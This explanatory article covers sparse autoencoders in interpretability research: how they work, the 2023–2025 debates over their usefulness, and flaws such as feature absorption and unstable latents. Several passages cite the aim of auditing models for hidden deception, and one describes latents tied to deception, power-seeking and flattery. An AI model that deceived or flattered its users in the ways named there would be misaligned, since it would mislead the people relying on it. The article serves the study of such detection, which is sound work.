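# How the 2024–2025 doubts about sparse autoencoders changed what newcomers to interpretability were told

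## What sparse autoencoders do and what they promised newcomers by mid-2024

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that people can name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of research that uses a model's weights and activations to explain its behaviour. In 2023 and 2024 it became the best-known technique in that branch and a common first project for people entering AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Beginners could start with little money, and it seemed that success could help researchers check whether a model was deceiving its users. In 2025 simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders in several tests, one of the leading teams turned to other work, and experienced researchers began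 to give newcomers different advice.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. A list of 512 numbers can also be treated as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions, so researchers speak of directions in activation space.

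Anthropic's plain-language account, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, notes that researchers can record every neuron in a model at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. But the neurons do not have consistent meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A single neuron in an older vision model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

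The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a concept that the model is thought to represent, usually as a direction in activation space. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so the features need only overlap slightly. These overlaps seldom cause trouble because most features are absent from most text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that if many features were active at once, interference between them would cancel the benefit of storing more of them. Superposition makes neurons harder for people to interpret because each one takes part in many features.

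Bricken's team tried to train models without superposition so that their neurons could be read directly, but the neurons still mixed concepts, even in models where only one could be active at a time. To explain why, the team considered a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and text containing four equally common features, A to D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes A with B. The team concluded that a separate tool had to separate the concepts after training.

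### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

The tool has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for each of a very large number of units, the latents:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The autoencoder learns the weights $w_i$ and the bias $b_i$. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a latent is either off or on at some positive strength. Researchers hope that each latent matches one feature of the model. In its papers, Anthropic calls the latents "features", which assumes that they do match.

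The decoder gives each latent a direction $d_i$ and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible, averaged over a great many activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write it as

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

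The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The second penalizes each active latent in proportion to its strength, and λ sets how large the penalty is. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise the network could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. When all directions have length one, the penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths.

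A small example with two-entry activations and three latents shows what the penalty does. The latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one, and the activation to explain is (1.2, 1.6). The third latent rebuilds it exactly at strength 2, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The first two together also rebuild it exactly at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, as do all three at strengths 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Since none of these leaves any error, only the penalty separates them. It is 2λ for the single latent, 2.8λ for the pair and 2.4λ for all three, so training favours the single latent. It does so whether the model treats the combination as one concept or two concepts merely happened to occur together, a weakness that researchers examined from 2024 on.

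The encoder has to reach this answer in one step, without searching. With weights of (10/9, 10/9) and a bias of −10/9, the third latent has strength 2 on (1.2, 1.6) and strength 0 on (1, 0) and (0, 1). With weights of (1, −0.75) and no bias, the first latent is off for (1.2, 1.6) and on for (1, 0). With weights of (−4/3, 1) and no bias, the second is off for (1.2, 1.6) and on for (0, 1). A real autoencoder learns such values during training, for thousands or millions of latents.

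The penalty also reduces accuracy. If the third latent's strength drops from 2 to *s*, the squared error rises to (2 − *s*)² while the penalty falls to λ*s*, and their sum is smallest at *s* = 2 − λ/2. The rebuilt activation is therefore slightly smaller than the real one, even when the set contains exactly the right direction.

### Linear probes and steering

Two other tools matter for what follows, because researchers later used them as the yardstick for sparse autoencoders.

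A linear probe detects one concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher gathers texts with and without the concept, for instance honest and dishonest answers, records the model's activations on them, and fits a direction *w* and a number *b* so that *w*·*x* + *b* is positive for one group and negative for the other. This takes little compute, but the researcher needs labelled examples and has to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and might turn up concepts that nobody had thought of, which was a large part of its appeal. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) warned that a probe can also mislead. For example, an image model may have a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes but does not yet combine them into a dog's head. A probe on that layer will still find a "dog detector", because snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog's head.

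Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. While the model runs, the researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction in its activations and observes how the output changes. The direction can come from the difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, from a probe, or from the decoder of a sparse autoencoder, where each latent supplies a direction, ideally with a known meaning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared some of these sources in an April 2024 progress update. It broke existing steering vectors into latents, found the latents highly interpretable, and used them to build new vectors. These sometimes worked better than the originals, but in other cases the team struggled to match the originals.

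### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Several groups arrived at sparse autoencoders at about the same time in 2023, building on the same earlier work. In October, Anthropic published the paper that made the method famous. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, which was about the simplest language model that nobody understood. They focused mostly on an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron.

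One of those latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic; the closest responded to a mixture of languages other than English. An autoencoder for a second model, which the team had trained from a different random start, produced a very similar latent whose activity correlated with the first's at 0.91. The team picked such cases because they are easy to test, so it also had a human annotator score a wider sample of neurons and latents. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator had no idea what it stood for, while the median latent scored 12, meaning the annotator had a confident and consistent explanation.

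The team acknowledged that it was harder to tell how much of the model this covered. When they replaced the real activations with the rebuilt ones, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer normally brings to its predictions. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents raised the figure to 94.5%. But larger autoencoders also split concepts more finely. A single latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, became three when the autoencoder grew from 512 latents to 4,096. The team supposed that an ideal set of features lay behind the splitting but could not check this, and they had no single measure of whether an autoencoder was working.

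The paper was unusually accessible to outsiders. Anthropic put every latent into an online browser where anyone could read the texts that activated it, and added an appendix of advice on training. The model was tiny by commercial standards. A student could copy the set-up on a modest scale, or skip the training and look for odd latents in the browser.

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported that these results carried over to a model people actually used, Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token. Many latents responded to the same idea in several languages, and even in images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. Some had to do with deception, power-seeking, flattery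 or security holes in code, and changing these altered what the model wrote. This result caught the attention of people worried about AI risk, but Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into it, because representing the idea of lying is different from being able to lie, and both are different from actually lying.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" also gave reasons for caution. The reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the 34 million latents never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use. The paper also said that the researchers lacked rigorous ways to tell whether the latents faithfully captured the model's computations.

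Most people remember the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. It was most active on references to the bridge and weakly active on similar bridges and nearby sights. When Anthropic held it at a high value, Claude brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this altered model for about a day. People could follow the demonstration without any mathematics, but outsiders could do little more than observe because Anthropic keeps its models' weights private.

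Google DeepMind filled that gap at the end of July 2024 by releasing Gemma Scope, several hundred trained sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of language models whose weights anyone can download. Newcomers could now skip the expensive step of training their own autoencoders. With one rented graphics processor, they could run a prompt through the smallest Gemma 2 model, see which latents became active at any layer, and use them to steer the model, all in one afternoon. People who did not program could look up latents on a public website, Neuronpedia.

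### What the early guides told entrants

The advice accompanying these tools was encouraging about the entry requirements and frank about the odds of success. Much of it came from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who worked at Anthropic and then at Google DeepMind. In an early guide to prerequisites, Nanda and Smith wrote that people "wildly overestimate" the core skills they need. They listed linear algebra, basic probability and calculus, Python, and a good grasp of the transformer, the design behind current language models. They suggested exercises such as a linear regression in a free online notebook and, as a harder one, writing and training a tiny version of GPT-2. After that, they advised people to stop collecting skills and start doing research.

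In a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda recalled that when he joined the field, so few people worked on it that he could expect to be among its leading researchers within a year. He estimated that 30 to 50 people worked on it by the time of the interview, and joked that anyone who wanted to be in early should hurry. By then, the people he mentored at MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, spent most of their first month on his written guide to getting started.

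Asked what the work was for, Nanda mainly emphasized auditing models for deception. He argued that a capable model that only tells people what they want to hear will behave just like an honest one, so at some point only their internal algorithms will reveal the difference. He distinguished this goal from work with linear probes, which he said needed few resources, scaled easily and was far from foolproof. He thought probes were worth trying mainly because it would be embarrassing to have skipped something that worked. Mechanistic interpretability was more ambitious, and he said that it might fail completely and that nobody should count on it.

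In May 2023 Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research and had started much of the field, suggested that a complete set of features might support the kind of claim safety requires, such as "this model will never lie". Such claims cover every situation, including untested ones, and ordinary machine learning can't support them because it measures averages over familiar data. With a complete list of features, researchers could go through it and in that sense cover everything the model is able to do. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative and gave it "a significant chance of not working". The same essay told readers that a young field does better when researchers follow their own taste and curiosity than when they reason backwards from safety goals, which in effect gave students permission to choose whatever first project looked interesting.

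By April 2024 the largest laboratories were prioritizing sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind said its interpretability team's two main goals were to scale them to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Its update was a set of short write-ups, several of them on failures. For example, the team could not get good results from one of Anthropic's training tricks without modifying it, and had trouble building toy models for testing the method. Small, self-contained questions like these suit a beginner with a few months to spend. Apart from mixed results on steering, the update includes no test of whether the autoencoders help with a problem outside interpretability.

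### The objection of August 2023 and the replies

Seven weeks before Anthropic's first big result with sparse autoencoders, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) questioned the purpose of interpretability research in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Segerie taught AI safety courses and later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety. His central claim was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. If a lab announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, he expected that it would have done so through ordinary prompting.

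He particularly attacked the plan to list all of a model's features. He argued that a feature is neither safe nor dangerous by itself, since a unit that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises guns in order to report them. The abilities that people fear, such as skill at hacking or awareness of being tested, belong to the whole system, and a model could deceive even if no single part of it is deceptive. He added that researchers had already labelled the neurons of vision models automatically, and that this had not changed how anyone makes those models safer. He knew of Anthropic's early work on separating features but doubted that it would answer these points.

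To support his complaint about newcomers, Charbel-Raphaël noted that 14 of the 16 final projects in the June 2023 course of ARENA, an intensive training programme in AI safety engineering, were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as those on other subjects, and the interpretability places at MATS were among the hardest to win, so people tried, failed and lost heart. He granted that interpretability was excellent bait for technical people, but thought most of them should then do something else, such as technical work that supports regulation, or tests for dangerous capabilities. The figures come from a handful of events in one year. They show what first attracted people and are weaker evidence of what those people went on to do.

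An organiser of that ARENA course disputed the reading, writing that the projects existed to teach engineering and teamwork and that interpretability suited that purpose. The organiser had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research. Another commenter thought the crowding had a social cause, because students in a small field follow whichever groups run courses and publish lists of open problems, and Nanda had published a list of 200.

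Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, rejected the basis of the argument. He wrote that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that interpretability was the best available route to a principled understanding of neural networks. But he agreed that junior researchers were probably putting too much weight on it. Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argued similarly in a public debate that September, recorded in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. He conceded that interpretability was "basically of no practical use for anything" so far, but thought this was normal for a new science. He believed researchers had been studying the wrong units, and compared looking for the meaning of a neuron to asking which transistor in a laptop belongs to the web browser. Because networks can handle data they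 have never seen, he reasoned, they must run something simpler than their many weights suggest, so a better description should exist.

This appeal to future breakthroughs gives newcomers no way to tell a promising line of research from a dead end, as Charbel-Raphaël said in reply to Ngo. Two other responses to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* were more concrete. One commenter said that success would require good explanations of parts of a model picked at random, whereas researchers had so far explained parts they chose themselves. Together, the explanations would have to account for well over 99% of the model's performance. The commenter estimated that explaining a trillion-parameter model would take 200,000 pages or more. Two months later, Anthropic reported 79% for a one-layer model, which was a real advance but still far below that standard.

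The other response came from a researcher at Google DeepMind, who wanted interpretability researchers to try their methods on downstream tasks, which can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as fixing a fault in a model. The researcher did not expect the methods to outperform others yet, but thought that such a task "keeps you honest" because people who have misunderstood the model will fail at it. The researcher added that colleagues disagreed because they thought work aimed at tasks would not lead to a full understanding of basic problems such as superposition.

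Sparse autoencoders partly changed Charbel-Raphaël's mind. In a later review of his own critical post, he wrote that their success had surprised him, since friends had tried the idea earlier without luck, and that listing a model's features no longer looked hopeless. He also admitted that he scheduled interpretability early in his own course because students enjoyed it so much. But he objected that the autoencoders explained only 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, and that Anthropic had not used the latents to remove harmful behaviour from the model. He still could not name one mechanistic interpretability technique that beat older methods at a realistic task with a goal outside interpretability.

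## Flaws found inside the method, 2024 to January 2025

Charbel-Raphaël complained that sparse autoencoders had not yet done anything useful. People who worked with them every day questioned instead whether the latents matched the concepts that the model itself uses, since nothing in an autoencoder's loss refers to those concepts. A latent that people can name may match one of them, or it may just be an efficient way of packing the data. Between the summer of 2024 and January 2025, several small teams studied the latents themselves to find out.

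### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described the best understood of these flaws in *A is for Absorption*, written at LASR Labs, a London programme for people entering AI safety research. This flaw occurs when a specific concept always comes with a more general one. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, but most words that start with S are not "short".

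Suppose a model stores "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and "short" as the perpendicular direction (0, 1), each at strength 1. Other words that start with S give the activation (1, 0), and "short" gives (1, 1). A person would want one latent for each concept, with both active on "short". Together they rebuild (1, 1) exactly, at a penalty of 2λ. But the autoencoder can give its second latent the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). At strength 1.41, this merged latent rebuilds (1, 1) alone, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The first latent must now stay off for "short", and encoder weights of (1, −1) achieve this by giving it strength 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on (1, 1). Both arrangements rebuild the activations exactly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, in which the "starts with S" latent fails to activate on "short".

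This works only because "short" never occurs without its initial S. If it did, the activation (0, 1) would require a third latent. Chanin and colleagues checked this on artificial data with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder merged that pair as described and still recovered the other two. The team also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

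They then looked for it in Gemma 2, using the Gemma Scope autoencoders and a simple spelling task in which the model names the first letter of a word. One latent seemed to detect an initial S. Its F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was off for "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction contained a small "starts with S" component. Switching off this latent harmed the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other. After the team removed the "starts with S" component, switching off the latent made little difference. The model had therefore been relying on letter information inside a latent that anyone would have labelled "short".

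Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. Their evidence comes from one spelling task, and they set their measure's thresholds by inspecting the data, though they think the measure undercounts absorption. Absorption is still a serious problem for auditing, because people usually check a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, which can reveal false alarms but not misses. A latent for deception could look flawless in an online browser and still fail to activate on some kind of lie.

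### Is there one right list?

Absorption is a flaw in individual latents. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had raised a broader hope that a large enough autoencoder would find the model's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) made this hope testable by defining a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones).

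To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger ones into smaller ones. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller autoencoder lacked the information it carries. If the latent makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller autoencoder already had that information and now counts it twice. The autoencoder with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in the one with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller autoencoder's error was noticeably higher on text where that latent was active. On average, this was true of all 657.

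Other latents in the larger autoencoders each resembled several latents from the smaller autoencoders. To explain why, Leask and colleagues imagined a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so an autoencoder with enough latents will learn "blue square" and drop "blue" and "square", even if colour and shape are unrelated.

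To test whether latents are atomic units, the team trained a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE" with 2,304 units, to rebuild the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder, using about four units for each. The meta-SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into units for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When a language model was given only the descriptions of a latent's parts and had to pick out that latent from five candidates, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues had already published this half of the work in August 2024 as *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a project from the MATS fellowship.

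The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of each latent remained unexplained. They also may not be more basic to how the model works, since even a good list of features might compress into a shorter one if some loss is allowed. The evidence that small autoencoders miss things is firmer, but Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no autoencoders near the size of Anthropic's largest. They advised trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task, rather than abandoning the method, and left open whether canonical units exist.

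Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested more directly than anyone before them whether autoencoders find a unique set of features. Both worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open models and tools. They pointed out that Olah's hope of certifying that a model will never lie seems to assume a single objective list of features. If such a list exists and autoencoders find it, two training runs that differ only in their random starting values should learn the same features.

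Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order. They paired each latent in the first with one in the second, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case, where 1 means the same direction. Only 42% of latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Across nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in no other run.

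Many of the unmatched latents were hard to explain, but not all. One run had a clear latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its nearest partner in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. Each run may therefore find a different sample of the model's real features. If so, larger autoencoders should overlap more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlapped less. The sampling explanation could still be right, because small autoencoders may mostly learn common concepts that every run finds, and the most frequently active latents did tend to be shared.

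The paper itself contained the best reply for defenders. Its main experiments used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents and set the rest to zero, with no penalty on strength. Runs of the older kind, which uses ReLU and a penalty, agreed much more with each other, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared. So some of the instability comes from a newer design that had become popular for its accuracy. EleutherAI suggested in a blog post that absorption might be the cause, since an autoencoder can merge concepts in different ways at nearly the same loss. The paper found little evidence that absorption was the main cause. Absorption becomes rarer when more latents are active at once, which should make runs agree more, but they agreed less.

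These results also weakened a check that researchers had relied on. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, an early attempt to reproduce the 2023 results, had treated a direction that appeared across different random starts as likely to be "a true thing about the model". That inference is still reasonable for a latent that passes the check, but most latents in a large TopK autoencoder would fail it. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every Gemma Scope autoencoder from the same random values, so users of that collection cannot easily run the check.

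### Latents from a network that has learned nothing

Also in January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bristol posted *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They reasoned that if latents reflect what a model has learned, an autoencoder trained on a model with random weights should produce meaningless latents.

The researchers compared five versions of the Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. The first was the normal trained model. Two others had their weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size, though one of them kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input token. The fourth was the model before any training. The fifth, a control, was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word had a different input each time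 it appeared. For each of 100 latents per autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation, then read passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the latent was active on those tokens.

The scores for random and trained models were close, and both were far from the control. Standard reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. The likely reason is that text has structure before a model processes it, since some words are common and each word enters as the same list of numbers every time. Random weights scramble those numbers but keep much of the pattern, and the autoencoder finds it.

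Readers quickly compared the result to a famous brain-imaging study that had found "activity" in a dead salmon. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, defenders blamed the scoring. Leo Gao, who had worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, said he would bet that latents from random networks are much worse than those from real ones. Another commenter noticed that the sampled latents from the random models each responded to a single token. Such latents score well because "active on this word" is easy to state and check. In a 2023 control with random weights, Bricken and colleagues had also found many single-token latents and could make little sense of the rest.

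Heap and colleagues had evidence for this reply in their own data. Latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in the trained models, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but not in the random models. In a later version, they gave the paper a more modest title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and stated that the result does not show that autoencoders fail to learn meaningful features of real models. The defenders were right about the latents, but researchers widely used the automatic score as evidence that latents meant something, and on this evidence a high average does not establish that.

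### Why better reconstruction could not settle it

The other common score was reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Researchers held the average number of active latents fixed and compared the errors of different designs. Researchers designed most new kinds of autoencoder to lower this error.

Absorption shows the problem with rewarding sparsity. In the example of "short", the faithful pair of latents and the merged version both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the merged version uses one active latent instead of two. It therefore gets the better score, even though its first latent is wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the limiting case, an autoencoder with a separate latent for every data point, which would be ideally sparse but explain nothing.

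The eight autoencoders that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 had the same problem in practice. From the smallest to the largest, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. By the usual score, this is steady progress, but the latents that could be split into Germany, science and fame came from the second largest autoencoder.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so researchers have to build artificial data to directly measure the gap between the variance an autoencoder explains and the share of true features it recovers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later did this. In the version presented at ICML, three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations, but the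 experiment shows that an autoencoder can explain much of the variance while recovering few of the true features.

Such papers remained very good first projects. A beginner could take GPT-2 Small and open training code, change how the encoder chooses its active latents, and plot a new curve against the old one. If the new curve was lower, the beginner had a result to write up and didn't need to settle what a feature is. Scoring the latents had also become cheap. EleutherAI released an open tool and estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods. Looking for flaws suited newcomers just as well. Absorption came out of one training programme and meta-SAEs out of another, and Chanin and colleagues noted that their toy models made it easy to test a proposed fix.

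### Matryoshka autoencoders and other repairs

The best-known fix is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) credits Nabeshima with a first version in 2024, though the paper itself favours transcoders, networks that predict a layer's output from its input. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) developed the idea. The latents have a fixed order, and training asks for several reconstructions at once: one from the first few latents, one from a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set. The group sizes can be fixed in advance or drawn at random during training.

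In the "short" example, suppose the smallest set contains only the latent for "starts with S". If that latent is inactive on (1, 1), the set rebuilds nothing and its squared error is 2. If it is active at strength 1, only the "short" part is missing and the error is 1. Turning the latent off now adds 1 to the error and lowers the penalty by 0.59λ, so it stays on unless λ is above about 1.7. The second latent then has to supply only what is specific to "short". According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), this design pushes early latents towards general features and later ones towards special cases, which reduces absorption.

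The extra demands make full reconstruction worse than it could be, so anyone who judged a Matryoshka autoencoder only by the usual score could easily reject it. The design also builds in the assumption that concepts run from general to specific, and it gives no reason to expect two training runs to agree.

Some apparent flaws turned out not to need repair. Researchers had suspected that latents active on a large share of tokens were noise from training, because they expected any one concept to be rare. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that these latents serve functions in the model's computation. So not everything odd about latents comes from the training procedure, and researchers have to examine each oddity separately.

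### Flaws as a list of projects

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* brought these criticisms to the widest audience in January 2025. Around 30 researchers from 18 organisations contributed, including people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Apollo Research. Several had helped find the flaws. Sharkey, Nanda and Joseph Bloom had co-written the paper on canonical units, and Bloom had also worked on absorption. Bushnaq, who had defended interpretability against Charbel-Raphaël in 2023, also contributed.

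Sharkey and colleagues wrote bluntly that sparse autoencoders still had large reconstruction errors, that sparsity was a poor proxy for interpretability, and that the theory behind the method was thin. But their review was a survey of open problems, so it also presented each weakness as work to be done. The field needed firmer foundations for the idea of a feature and better ways to check explanations. A student looking for a project in early 2025 could learn from the review that the field's best-known tool might be dividing models up in the wrong places, and still find more work to do on it than before.

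## Tests against simpler methods in early 2025

Chanin, Leask and others had shown that latents often miss concepts or split them in odd places. Between October 2024 and March 2025, four teams published tests of whether sparse autoencoders were useful despite these flaws. Each team chose a task that anyone can describe without mentioning interpretability, as a Google DeepMind researcher had urged in 2023, and compared autoencoders with simpler methods. Such a test doesn't require a list of the model's true features, because anyone can check whether a classifier gives the right answer.

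### Probing under difficult conditions

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports the broadest test, on 113 datasets. Each dataset is built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, or whether one statement follows from another. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work as a project in the MATS fellowship, with Nanda as senior author.

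An autoencoder computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. The team therefore expected ordinary probes to win when there were plenty of correctly labelled examples, but hoped latents would help in harder conditions, such as when examples were scarce. An activation in Gemma 2 9B, the model it mainly used, has more than 3,500 numbers. Given 50 labelled texts, a linear probe can almost always find a direction that separates them perfectly, even if the labels are random, so it may learn a coincidence. A probe restricted to 16 latents is much less likely to do this, and if one of those latents matches the concept, that latent is nearly enough by itself.

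As baselines, the team trained five standard kinds of classifier on the raw activation at the last token of each text, including logistic regression (the usual way to fit a linear probe) and a small neural network. For the autoencoder probes, the team ran the same activation through a Gemma Scope encoder, found the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two groups of texts, and fitted a logistic regression to those latents alone.

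The team scored every probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random text that has the concept than to a random text that lacks it. A perfect probe gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold chosen to separate yes from no.

With so many autoencoders and settings to try, a researcher who picked the best autoencoder probe by its test results could mistake luck for an advantage. Kantamneni and Engels therefore chose methods without using the test data. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on separate validation data and recorded its performance on the test data. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with the autoencoder probes added. They called the procedure the "quiver of arrows" because it measures how much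 a new method, like an extra arrow, adds to those a researcher already has.

Under ordinary conditions, with up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the score because the method that does best on validation data sometimes does worse on the test. The team also tried harder conditions, varying the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. They found no meaningful gain at any setting, although the procedure picked autoencoder probes for as many as 40 datasets.

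To test the effect of wrong labels, the team randomly flipped up to half of the training labels. This also corrupted the validation data, so the team compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage for the autoencoder. It made the same comparison on eight datasets whose test texts differed in kind from the training texts, for example by being in another language or naming cartoon characters instead of historical figures. On these datasets, the autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression.

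One of these eight, on whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", shows what went wrong. A single latent detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the team translated the sentences into French. It was strongly active on the English phrase but inactive on the French one. Anthropic had found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the same idea in several languages, but someone who had read only this latent's English examples would have had no indication that it was specific to English.

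### How the early promise disappeared

After the project's initial two-week sprint, Kantamneni and Engels thought autoencoder probes were useful when examples were scarce or mislabelled. They were also excited about using latents to find faults in datasets. They became less hopeful about both as they worked harder on the baselines.

One test used CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences from linguistics publications, each labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Classifications based on a latent that was active on ungrammatical text repeatedly differed from the official labels, and often seemed to be correct. The team had three large language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the label for 25% of them. On those sentences, the single latent matched the language models much more often than logistic regression did. But the researchers also found mislabelled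 sentences by checking where logistic regression differed from the labels.

Another dataset required telling text by ChatGPT from text by people. One latent did this with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, a spurious correlation that predicted the label in this dataset but had nothing to do with the concept. When the team ran its ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, the probe was also most active on punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues still considered autoencoders more convenient for finding such correlations, because Neuronpedia already provides labels for the latents. They also noted that a set of latents can reveal several clues at once, whereas a probe gives only one direction.

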